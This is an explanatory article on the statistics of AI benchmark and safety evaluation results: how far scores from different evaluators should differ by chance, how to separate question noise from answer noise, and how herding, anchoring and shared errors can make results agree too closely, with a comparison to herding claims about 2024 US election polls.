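# Convergence and herding in published AI benchmark and safety evaluation results

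## What does it mean for evaluation results to agree too closely?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers test their own models before release, and companies, government institutes and academic groups test them again afterwards. An *evaluator* is whoever runs a test and publishes the result. Different evaluators often publish nearly the same figure for a model. The figure may well be right, as readers will naturally assume, but chance affects every test result, so separate results should differ by an amount that statistics can estimate. When they differ by less than that, the agreement may have a cause other than accuracy, such as evaluators using the same flawed questions or looking at one another's numbers before publishing.

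The most common kind of evaluation is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the basic method as keeping some data apart from training, ranking models on it and letting their builders compete. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a convenient example because it is small and widely used. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA so that a web search would not help much. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The Diamond version keeps 198 of the hardest questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified for Diamond only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it did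 not.

A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model could cause harm, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it refuses to. Some safety evaluations are benchmarks on a dangerous subject. NAAIMES's *Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, covers automated tests but not red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, or agentic evaluations, in which the model works through long tasks with software tools. The published result of a safety evaluation is often a verdict, such as "below the threshold for concern", without a percentage.

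### From a run to a published score

A *harness* is the software that puts questions to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same 198 questions, but they use different harnesses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four popular harnesses in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Each worded its instructions differently, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, ranged from 0 to 1.

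The harness adds its instructions to each question and sends it to the model, usually through a company that hosts the model online. Some hosts that Epoch AI tried returned empty or cut-off answers. The harness then looks for an answer in the form it asked for, and a strict harness gives no points for any other form. For this reason, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch's runs, well below what guessing would earn. The score is the share of questions that the harness marks correct. Some evaluators run the test once, while others average over repeated runs (Epoch runs most models 16 times on this test). Finally, someone decides whether the run looks sound, whether to try again with other settings, and which figure to publish.

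On a simple test such as GPQA Diamond, the choice of prompt and temperature often matters little. When Epoch AI varied both for one open model, gpt-oss, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce on so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, changing the software that gives the model its tools shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11%. Results on GPQA Diamond can also differ widely. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch ran the model 16 times and got 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. When NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*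 that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### The standard error

To judge whether results agree too closely, we need to know how far apart they should be. The usual starting point is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates when only chance separates them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this to AI tests by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a huge pool of similar questions that could have been used. The model would answer some fixed share of that pool correctly, and its score estimates that share.

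If a model has probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn question right, its mark on that question (1 or 0) has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, evaluators use the observed score as *p*. For a model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by the 198 questions gives about 0.00081, and the square root of that is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Each question is worth about half a point, so this standard error is equivalent to five or six questions going the other way. The standard error is largest at a score of 50% (3.6 points) and shrinks towards the top of the scale (1.5 points at 95%). Evaluators use this formula or something very close to it. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public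 harness, includes December 2025 results of 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The formula reproduces both standard errors.

Most developers who draw error bars extend them one standard error either side of the score. A band of that width catches the true value only about 68% of the time, as Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which for the 80% model gives a range from 74.4% to 85.6%.

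The formula, however, describes how well a score represents the whole pool of possible questions. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government, reports that NIST's statistical guidance makes the same distinction, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across similar questions generally. Two evaluators who use the same 198 questions share any error from which questions were drawn (question noise), so their scores can differ only because the model answers differently on different occasions (answer noise). For judging agreement, 2.8 points is therefore the right margin when evaluators each drew their own questions, but too wide when they used the same ones.

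A *null model* is a prediction of how much results should vary if nobody copied, adjusted or selected them. Statisticians call it *underdispersion* when results vary less than the null model predicts and *overdispersion* when they vary more. The ten-point gap over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is overdispersion because it is more than three times Epoch's standard error, and luck alone would very rarely produce it.

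### Who is agreeing about what

People use "the results agree" for three situations that call for different treatment.

One kind of agreement is between evaluators who test the same model. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, though for Mistral Large it used an outside figure that the company had endorsed. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek reported 71.5% and Epoch measured 71.7%. Epoch found no significant difference in any pair and concluded that systematic overestimation by developers is rare.

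That test detects only gaps that are too large, so a developer who had copied Epoch's number outright would pass it. The eight gaps are also a little curious for being so small. None exceeds Epoch's standard error, although if gaps scattered with that standard error, about a third of them, or two or three of the eight, should exceed it. This is weak evidence of anything, because eight pairs are few and both sides used the same questions, which means the standard error overstates how far apart their results should be. Still, it is right to ask whether the gaps are too small, because the developer and Epoch are trying to measure the same thing.

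Scores from rival models on one benchmark are a different matter, because each score estimates a different quantity. If five companies' models all score between 88% and 91%, the models may really be that close in ability. A null model would have to assume how much the models differ in ability, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Chance sets only a minimum spread, since even five identical models should differ by answer noise. Above that minimum, closely bunched scores can make a ranking meaningless without being suspicious. A re-analysis of one public leaderboard in *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. That is a reason to distrust the ranking, but not to think that anybody adjusted a score.

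Finally, several organizations may reach the same safety verdict on one model. They are again measuring the same quantity, provided that they tested the same version of the model and mean the same thing by "dangerous". Spread here means disagreement about the verdict, and verdicts are so coarse that organizations can easily all agree without influencing one another. If each has a 90% chance of calling a certain model safe, five organizations working independently will all call it safe 59% of the time. With twenty organizations the figure drops to 12%, so unanimity might raise some suspicion that they did not work independently.

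The spread of results can be too small, in the strict sense, when several evaluators score the same model or several organizations judge it. For rival models, "too close" usually means only that their scores are too close to rank the models.

### How results come to agree

*Convergence* means that published results lie close together, whatever the cause. For example, if four universities test a model and publish scores of 79%, 80%, 80% and 81%, their results converge, but we can't conclude anything further from that alone.

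*Herding* is convergence that arises because evaluators adjust or withhold results in light of those already published. The term comes to AI from opinion polling, among other fields. *Election Polling Resources*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), applies it to pollsters who use existing polls to adjust how they present their own. This includes both changing the numbers to resemble other polls and deciding whether to release a poll based on how it compares. In AI, suppose a company measures 73% for a model that three others have put at 80%. Fearing that it will look incompetent, it either tweaks the scoring rule until the figure reaches 79% or drops the project without publishing. In both cases the published results agree more closely than they should, even though in the second every published number is honest. No published study appears to have tested AI evaluation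 results for herding, so it remains a possibility whose size has not been measured.

*Anchoring*, which is harder to object to, means checking, rerunning or correcting an evaluation until its result comes close to a known number. When that number is somebody else's published result, anchoring is a form of herding, even if nobody has bad intent. For example, an evaluator might get 72% where the developer announced 80%, suspect a bug, find and correctly fix one, get 79% and stop looking. A first result of 80% would have prompted no search, so bugs that happen to bring the score near the known number go unfixed. Something like this is ordinary practice. According to Epoch AI, evaluators who access open models through outside hosts have to experiment a good deal to replicate known scores, because a host may be serving the model badly. This is a sensible way to catch a broken connection, and Epoch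 offers no evidence that it has distorted a published score, but it makes the replication less independent than it looks.

*Selection* occurs when an evaluator runs several versions of an analysis and reports one because of its result. For example, a developer might try five prompts, get scores between 76% and 82%, and publish the 82%. Selection doesn't require knowing anyone else's results, but an evaluator who picks the version closest to a rival's figure is both selecting and herding.

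A *shared error* is a mistake common to several evaluations that makes them agree on a wrong value. Suppose the answer key of a 198-question test is wrong on six questions that a strong model answers correctly. Every evaluator who uses the key will score that model about three percentage points too low, and their results will agree even if none of them has seen another's work.

### Close to each other, close to the truth

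Imagine a model that would answer exactly 80% of all suitable questions correctly, and three alternative sets of results from four evaluators.

| | Published scores (%) | Average | Highest minus lowest | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and right | 79, 80, 80, 81 | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| Close and wrong | 85, 86, 86, 87 | 86 | 2 | 6 |
| Scattered and right | 77, 78, 82, 83 | 80 | 6 | 0 |

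Published results don't include the last column. Without it, the close-and-right and close-and-wrong sets look equally trustworthy. The scattered set looks the least trustworthy, although its least accurate score is only 3 points off, while the best score in the close-and-wrong set is 5 points off. The scattered scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, almost exactly what the formula predicts for evaluators who each drew their own 198 questions. Both close sets vary less than the formula predicts, yet one of them is perfectly accurate, so unusually close agreement doesn't show whether the scores are right or wrong.

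Herding around an inflated first result could produce a set of scores that are close together but wrong. So could a shared error. If the model had memorised the answers to a dozen of the 198 questions in training, and would otherwise have got them wrong, every evaluator who used those questions would overestimate its score by about 6 points. US polls in 2024 clustered tightly but still overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average, and the tests reported in AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (2025) showed no sign of herding. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its eight-model comparison, which uses its own scores as the standard. The comparison would not reveal a bias in Epoch AI's method, and if the developers had the same bias, their scores would still match Epoch AI's.

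## How far apart should results fall by chance?

A model might take a 198-question test, the length of GPQA Diamond, and always get 140 questions right and 28 wrong, with an even chance on each of the other 30 every time it takes the test. On average it gets 155 right, a score of 78.3%. If several evaluators test this model, their scores will differ even if none of them copies, adjusts or selects results. How much they differ depends on whether the evaluators use the same questions and how many times each runs the test.

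### Question noise and answer noise

Miller separates the mark on a question into the model's chance of getting that question right, written *x*, and the luck of the particular answer. Differences in *x* between questions produce question noise, and the luck produces answer noise. For marks of 1 or 0, the two variances add up to the variance of the mark *s* on a randomly drawn question:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[x(1-x)]$$

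E stands for the average over questions. In the example, only the 30 uncertain questions contribute answer noise. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 7.5, or 0.038 averaged over all 198 questions. For question noise, *x* is 1 on 140 questions, 0 on 28 and 0.5 on 30, and the variance of those values is 0.132. The two add up to 0.170, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a score of 78.3%. The usual standard error therefore covers both kinds of noise but doesn't show how much each contributes.

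Both kinds of noise separate evaluators who each draw fresh questions, but only answer noise separates those who use the same ones, since an easy set raises all their scores equally. With *n* questions and *K* runs per evaluator, the expected standard deviations between evaluators are:

$$SD_{\text{fresh}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{E}[x(1-x)]/K}{n}} \qquad SD_{\text{same}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{E}[x(1-x)]}{nK}}$$

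Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the right-hand formula by rerunning a whole test on fixed questions: the variance between the reruns is answer noise and nothing else. (Wang's names for the two are data noise and prediction noise.) For the example model, the formulas give these results:

| | Standard deviation between evaluators (points) | Average gap between two evaluators (points) | Chance that two evaluators finish within two questions of each other |
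|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions, one run each | 2.9 | 3.3 | 24% |
| Same questions, one run each | 1.4 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Same questions, average of eight runs each | 0.5 | 0.6 | 87% |

Evaluators who each averaged eight runs of the same questions would nearly always agree within a point, but an analyst who expected 2.9 points of spread would find that agreement rather surprising.

On this basis, the eight small gaps between Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores and the developers' look less surprising than they first seemed. If a developer ran the example model once and Epoch ran it 16 times, the average gap would be only 1.1 points. The actual gaps for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were 1.2 and 0.2 points. If the developer had also averaged 16 runs, the average gap would be 0.4 points, and a gap of 1.2 would be fairly large. So it is hard to judge whether a gap is suspiciously small without knowing how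 many runs each side averaged.

### Measuring answer noise

One published percentage isn't enough to work out answer noise, because a model that always gets the same 155 questions right would have the same average score as the example model but no answer noise. The evaluator has to run the test at least twice and keep the mark on every question. With two runs, answer noise is half the share of questions whose mark changed. The example model's mark would change on about 15 of the 198 questions, a share of 0.076, and half of that is 0.038, as before.

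Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds this kind of check into a safety test. Before looking for a change in a model's behaviour, he compares two independent samples of the unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. He also cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version of a model disagreed with itself on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. On a 198-question test, those rates would separate single runs by at most 0.8 and 1.3 points. The gaps could be smaller because two different answers may both be wrong.

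### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent of one another. Many tests break this assumption. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions together. MGSM puts the same 250 mathematics problems into ten languages. In such cases the test contains less independent information than the number of questions suggests, and Miller corrects the standard error by treating each group as a unit:

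$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

*D* is the number of marks by which the model's total on group *c* differs from what its average score would predict. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, these differences are large and the standard error grows. When every group is a single question, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and nearly doubled it on MGSM. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found increases of 1.4 to 2.1 times in simulated tests, with larger increases when groups were bigger and their questions more alike.

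Safety tests often have this structure because their designers reword one question several ways. Kaplan's test of whether a model seeks extra resources has 180 questions, made up of 30 scenarios worded six ways each, so he treats the scenario as the independent unit.

The effect of grouping on agreement again depends on whether evaluators use the same questions. Suppose the 198 questions in the example came in 99 pairs, and the model had the same chance of answering each question in a pair correctly. If two evaluators each drew fresh pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points instead of 2.9. If they used the same pairs, the standard deviation would still be 1.4 points, provided that the model answered each question independently, because grouping only adds to question noise.

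### Comparing two models on the same questions

Shared questions also help an evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better. If models A and B sit the same test and find the same questions hard, much of the question noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_A) + \operatorname{Var}(s_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

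Here *s̄* is a model's score on the whole test, and the covariance measures how far the two models agree on which questions are hard. A *paired comparison* uses this agreement by comparing the models' scores on each question. In the extreme case, two evaluators test the same model, which has the same chance of answering each question correctly both times, so the question noise cancels and only twice the answer noise remains.

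Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging reduce the standard error on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. Without either, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 6 points, so one model has to lead by about 12 points for the lead to be statistically significant. Pairing, which takes into account that both models faced the same problems, lowers the standard error to 4 points. Averaging over many answers without pairing also lowers it to 4 points, and doing both lowers it to 1 or 2 points.

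Comparing many models at once also raises the chance that some pair will look different by luck. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested every pair in the usual way, he found at least one false difference 19% of the time. He then compared six real models with close scores on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at first, but only three did after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

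The same arithmetic gives the minimum spread to expect among rival models. If five models identical to the one in the example each took the same 198-question test once, the best score would on average be about 3.2 points above the worst.

### Repeated runs

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) reports that evaluators often take just one answer per question, or use settings that remove the randomness, and recommends taking several answers instead. How much this helps depends on the balance between the two kinds of noise. Miller gives the example of a test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Taking two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third is question noise.

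In the 198-question example, question noise makes up more than three quarters of the variance, so repeating the evaluation only slightly reduces the standard error for generalising to new questions, from 2.9 points to 2.6 with eight runs. Between evaluators who use the same questions, however, eight runs reduce the expected spread from 1.4 points to 0.5.

A common mistake is to treat all the answers from repeated runs as if they came from different questions. Eight runs of 198 questions produce 1,584 answers, and the ordinary formula then gives a standard error of 1.0 point. The correct figure is 2.6 points for a new set of questions and 0.5 for a rerun of the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error by giving 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each. The pooled error bars were typically about half the correct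 width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99. For GPT-4.1, pooling gave a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, when the correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the same ones. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking could have been due to chance.

### Temperature

At a temperature of zero, a model in principle gives the same answer every time, so there is no answer noise. If the model then got 18 of the example's 30 uncertain questions right and 12 wrong, every evaluator would publish 79.8%. Their agreement would show only that they had used the same questions and settings.

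Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores look steadier. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a model at temperature zero always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and incorrectly where it was below. Answer noise disappears, but question noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total noise in a single run stays the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75%.

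Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. In comparisons between models, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, and the total was about the same at both settings. Because evaluators share the question noise, two who both use a low temperature should agree more closely than two who both use a high one, even though the usual standard error is about the same.

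In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in hardware and software produced standard deviations of up to nine points at that setting.

### How large the two noises are

Wang mainly measured noise in comparisons between pairs of models on several tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he used about 1,000 answers per question from each model. When two models had similar scores, answer noise was about twice as large as question noise. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, he compared two versions of a model in training and found that answer noise was about six times as large as question noise. Wang also found that the total noise in a comparison was easy to predict, because the standard error of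 the difference between two models was usually close to the ordinary standard error of either model's own score.

Zhou and colleagues measured the scores of single models and found that question noise made up 74% of the variance in the typical model's score, and between 59% and 95% across the 14 models in their summary. This is compatible with Wang's apparently opposite finding, because Wang's ratios describe differences between models, where most of the question noise has already cancelled.

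Evaluators who test the same model need the single-model figures. Wang fits his data with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how a model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question. The fit implies that a single model's variance is half question noise and half answer noise. For a model scoring 78% on 198 questions, the scores of evaluators who each ran the test once would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The shares that Zhou and colleagues measured would give 1.5 points for their typical model and 0.7 to 1.9 points across the range. The example's 1.4 points is therefore realistic, but an actual model could easily have half as much answer noise or 50% more.

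Some of the difference may come from the tests. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and on average their models got the same result in all five attempts at a problem 80% of the time, which leaves little room for answer noise. They warn that a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would change the balance.

### More variation than coin flips

The null model so far treats repeated answers to one question as flips of the same coin, which makes the number of successes *binomial*. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this model predicts, especially when models work as agents. They found strong overdispersion on AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, and on Toolathlon, which tests how well agents carry out tasks with software tools. Accounting for the overdispersion hardly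 changed the ranking of the agents, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty in the scores.

Their starting point is a *Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing. It gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty, and an agent's chance on a task depends only on those two numbers. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, a study of AI tools that look for security flaws, write out a model of this kind (Buran and Čadek are among the co-authors):

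$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \theta_i - \delta_j$$

The ability of agent *i* is *θ*, the difficulty of task *j* is *δ*, and *α* sets the overall level. A binomial version would flip a coin with probability *p* once for each run. The *beta-binomial* version first draws a new probability from a beta distribution centred on *p*, and then uses that same coin for all of the runs. The concentration parameter, *κ*, controls how far the new probability can stray from *p*. The number of successes *y* in *m* runs then has this variance:

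$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{ij}) = m\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\left[1 + \frac{m-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

When *κ* is very large, the bracket is close to 1 and the result is binomial. When *κ* is small, runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For eight runs of a task on which the model predicts a 50% chance of success, the binomial standard deviation is 1.4 successes. With *κ* = 3 it is 2.3, so one or seven successes would no longer be unusual.

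Simecek and colleagues gave ten inexpensive models 95 known security flaws to find, with four attempts at each. The beta-binomial version of the statistical model predicted held-out results far better than the binomial one, by 155 on a logarithmic scale of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21. All of them worked for or with the company that built the benchmark, though they have released the data for others to check.

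This evidence doesn't necessarily mean that separate evaluators' scores will be further apart. Runs on a task could have similar outcomes because the agent is unusually good or bad at that task, which a Rasch model with one ability per agent can't express. Every evaluator would encounter the same strength or weakness, so it would not separate their scores. The runs could also have similar outcomes because they share conditions that differ between evaluators' sessions, such as the company hosting the model or the tools available to it, and those differences would separate the scores. If all the runs come from one session, a small *κ* is compatible with both explanations. Distinguishing these explanations would take runs from several sessions or evaluators.

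In the 198-question example, suppose that the model's chance on each of the 30 uncertain questions varies between evaluators, independently from question to question and with *κ* = 3. The standard deviation between eight-run averages then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Between single runs it stays at 1.4, because one flip of a coin whose unknown bias is fair on average is no more variable than one flip of a fair coin. A change that shifts many questions in the same direction increases the standard deviation more. If half the evaluators use settings that raise the model's chance on all 30 questions from 50% to 60%, and the other half use settings that lower it to 40%, the standard deviation is 2.0 points for single runs and 1.6 for eight-run averages. Averaging more runs reduces it only a little further, since each evaluator repeats the same settings.

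Because of this extra variation, a test based on the coin-flip null model can miss herding. Scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 points would look normal under that model, but they are closer together than expected if differences in settings alone should have produced a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

### Standard errors that are too small

The usual standard error formula can also fail on small tests. A model that answers all 30 questions of a short test correctly has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually understate uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised ones. Wang interprets their findings more mildly and thinks that with 100 questions the formula's inaccuracy matters only for extreme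 results.

Messing studies choices that evaluators make before calculating results, such as how to word the prompt and which AI model to use as a judge, marking responses when no answer key exists. In his tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. Adding questions shrinks the usual error bars but not the error from using one particular judge, so these error bars miss the true value more often on longer tests.

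The size of the problem depends heavily on the kind of test. For the safety analysis, Messing had three AI judges mark 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance, while prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored by answer key rather than by judges, four versions of the prompt gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and most of the variance came from the questions.

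Judges affect agreement between evaluators in the same way as questions do. If each evaluator uses a different judge, their safety scores should differ by much more than answer noise alone would produce. If they all use the same judge, a lenient one raises every score, so the scores can be close even though another judge would have given quite different results.

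## What happened when polls and physics results agreed too well?

Pollsters and physicists have argued for decades about results that agree suspiciously closely. An election or a better experiment eventually shows how far off those results were, a check that AI evaluators usually lack.

### One in 9.5 trillion

Before the November 2024 US presidential election, many polls in the seven swing states showed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump almost level. The poll analyst Nate Silver accused the pollsters of herding. According to Prospect's *US election pollsters weren’t as far off as people think* (2024), he put the odds of random samples clustering so closely at one in 9.5 trillion.

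That figure assumes simple random sampling, in which every voter is equally likely to be in the sample and the pollster reports the raw answers. For a poll of 800 people in a tied race, the standard error is then 1.8 points for one candidate's share and 3.5 points for the lead, since a voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes. About 52% of such polls would show a lead of 2.5 points or less, but about 80% of the swing-state polls did. With 100 polls, the chance of 80 or more being that close is about one in 170 million, and with more polls at the same 80% rate, it soon falls to one in trillions.

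The economist Justin Wolfers replied that most of these polls weren't simple random samples. About two thirds of them weighted by recalled past vote, which means that the pollster asked people how they had voted in 2020 and gave extra weight to whichever side was underrepresented. Wolfers reckoned that 90% of the polls weighted in this way should show a lead of 2.5 points or less, along with 52% of the rest:

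$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 52\% \approx 77\%$$

The observed 80% is hardly different from the expected 77%. If 77% is right, 80 or more polls out of 100 would come out that close about 30% of the time.

### Why weighting reduces the spread

Prospect explains the effect with an election in Narnia. Half the population lives in the north and votes for the Lion, and the other half lives in the south and votes for the Witch. A random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points because it might include too many people from one region. A pollster who took exactly half the sample from each region would get the result right every time. Any number of pollsters could do the same and publish identical figures without seeing one another's work.

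In the United States, past vote has the same role as the region. The polls for which Prospect had the breakdown all showed more than 90% of Trump's 2020 voters staying with him and more than 90% of Joe Biden's moving to Harris.

Sam Wang (2024) gave a less extreme example on election day in *Herding, or judgment?* (He is not the Wang who measured noise in AI tests.) His imaginary electorate is 45% Democratic-leaning, 10% independent and 45% Republican, and the three groups vote for the Democrat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. He simulated 10,000 samples, and the results were much closer together after he reweighted each sample to the known sizes of the groups.

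The mathematics is the same as for question noise and answer noise. A single vote in this electorate has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.144 comes from differences between the groups and 0.106 from unpredictability within them. Weighting fixes the group sizes, which removes the between-group variance, just as using the same questions removes question noise. For a poll of 800 people, the standard error of the lead falls from 3.5 points to 2.3.

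Wolfers's 90% figure requires more loyal voters than Wang's example has. In a poll of 800 people who all voted in 2020, about 95% of each side's voters must stay loyal for 90% of weighted polls to fall within 2.5 points. If only 90% stay loyal, the figure for weighted polls is 76%, and the expected share of all polls within 2.5 points drops from 77% to 68%. The chance of finding 80 such polls in 100 would then be less than 1%, although larger samples would raise it. So Wolfers's reply refutes the odds in the trillions, but it can't rule out a modest amount of herding.

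Weighting also biases polls if the target is wrong. Suppose pollsters weight their samples to contain equal numbers of past Trump and Biden voters, but the actual voters split 52 to 48 in Trump's favour. With 95% loyalty on both sides, Trump wins by 3.6 points while the polls on average show a tie. The polls would differ from one another by only about 1.5 points, and their spread would not reveal the mistake.

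AAPOR describes several ways this can happen. People misremember or misreport how they voted, and voter files can be out of date. Forcing a sample to match the previous electorate also makes a poll less responsive to real change. In 2024, people who had not voted in 2020 leaned Republican, and many polls underestimated their share of the electorate.

### The AAPOR investigation

The AAPOR task force, which reported in 2025, first calculated the standard deviation of the leads within each battleground state that had at least five presidential polls in the last two weeks of the campaign. The average was 2.3 points in 2024, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Simple random samples of 800 people would produce a spread close to the two earlier figures and clearly larger than the 2024 figure.

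The task force then used release dates to look for herding. For each poll, it calculated the distance from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before release, and the distance from the average in the seven days after. A pollster can only adjust a result towards polls that are already public, so herding should leave a poll closer to the earlier average. Overall, the two distances did not differ significantly, even after allowing for each firm's usual lean. One firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in forty firms that don't herd would show this by chance, so a single case among many firms is weak evidence of herding.

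This test could miss herding towards an average that stays the same. If the first few polls show a tie and every later pollster adjusts towards a tie, each poll will be about as close to the later ones as to the earlier ones. The test works best when the average moves, but AAPOR notes that the polls moved only slightly in 2024 despite a series of extraordinary events.

A third piece of evidence doesn't depend on timing. The task force obtained the raw answers behind 59 poll samples and reweighted them all to common targets. Among the 48 samples that recorded people's 2020 vote, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before weighting and 5.2 points after weighting by demographics. Adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 4.1 points, on nearly the same set of samples. With the firms' own weights, it was 4.8 points. If the firms had chosen their weights to match one another's results, their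 figures should have been closer together than those the task force produced, but they were more spread out than the figures weighted by demographics and 2020 vote. The firms supplied this data voluntarily, though, and a firm that had tampered with its results would have had good reason to withhold it.

AAPOR found no evidence of herding and concluded that wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting had probably reduced the spread. It also found that firms that agreed about the overall race disagreed sharply about how particular groups were voting. Some surveys had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others had her behind. Weighting by past vote would explain this, because it stabilises the overall lead but not the lead within each group. But pollsters who simply altered their headline figures would produce the same pattern.

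### Close together and wrong in the same direction

Prospect calculates that swing-state polls gave Trump 50.2% of the two-party vote on average, and that he received 51.5%, so his lead was 3 points instead of 0.4. The polling averages in all seven states were wrong in the same direction, which random error alone would rarely produce. In AAPOR's figures for all types of contest, 2024 was the third presidential election in a row in which polls overstated Democratic margins. The shared error was larger in 2020 (4.6 points) than in 2024 (2.7 points), even though the 2020 polls were more scattered.

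In the reweighting experiment, the samples still had an average error of 3.4 points after the task force adjusted for both demographics and 2020 vote. AAPOR attributes a moderate share of the error in the published polls to turnout, which rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden. Most surveys had assumed an electorate much like 2020's.

Shared errors are normal in polling. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error implied. All the polls in an election shared an error of about 2 points on average. They also varied around that shared error by more than simple random sampling would predict, so in those years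 Silver's null model would have underestimated the variation instead of overestimating it.

The statistical model that they fitted has this variance for poll *i* in election *r*:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_r^2$$

The first term is the variance from random sampling, where *p* is the expected share and *n* is the number of respondents. The second is extra variance between polls, which can't be negative because it is a square. The model can therefore describe overdispersion but not underdispersion. If the polls were herded, the estimate of the extra variance would be close to zero, and the model would still predict more spread than there was.

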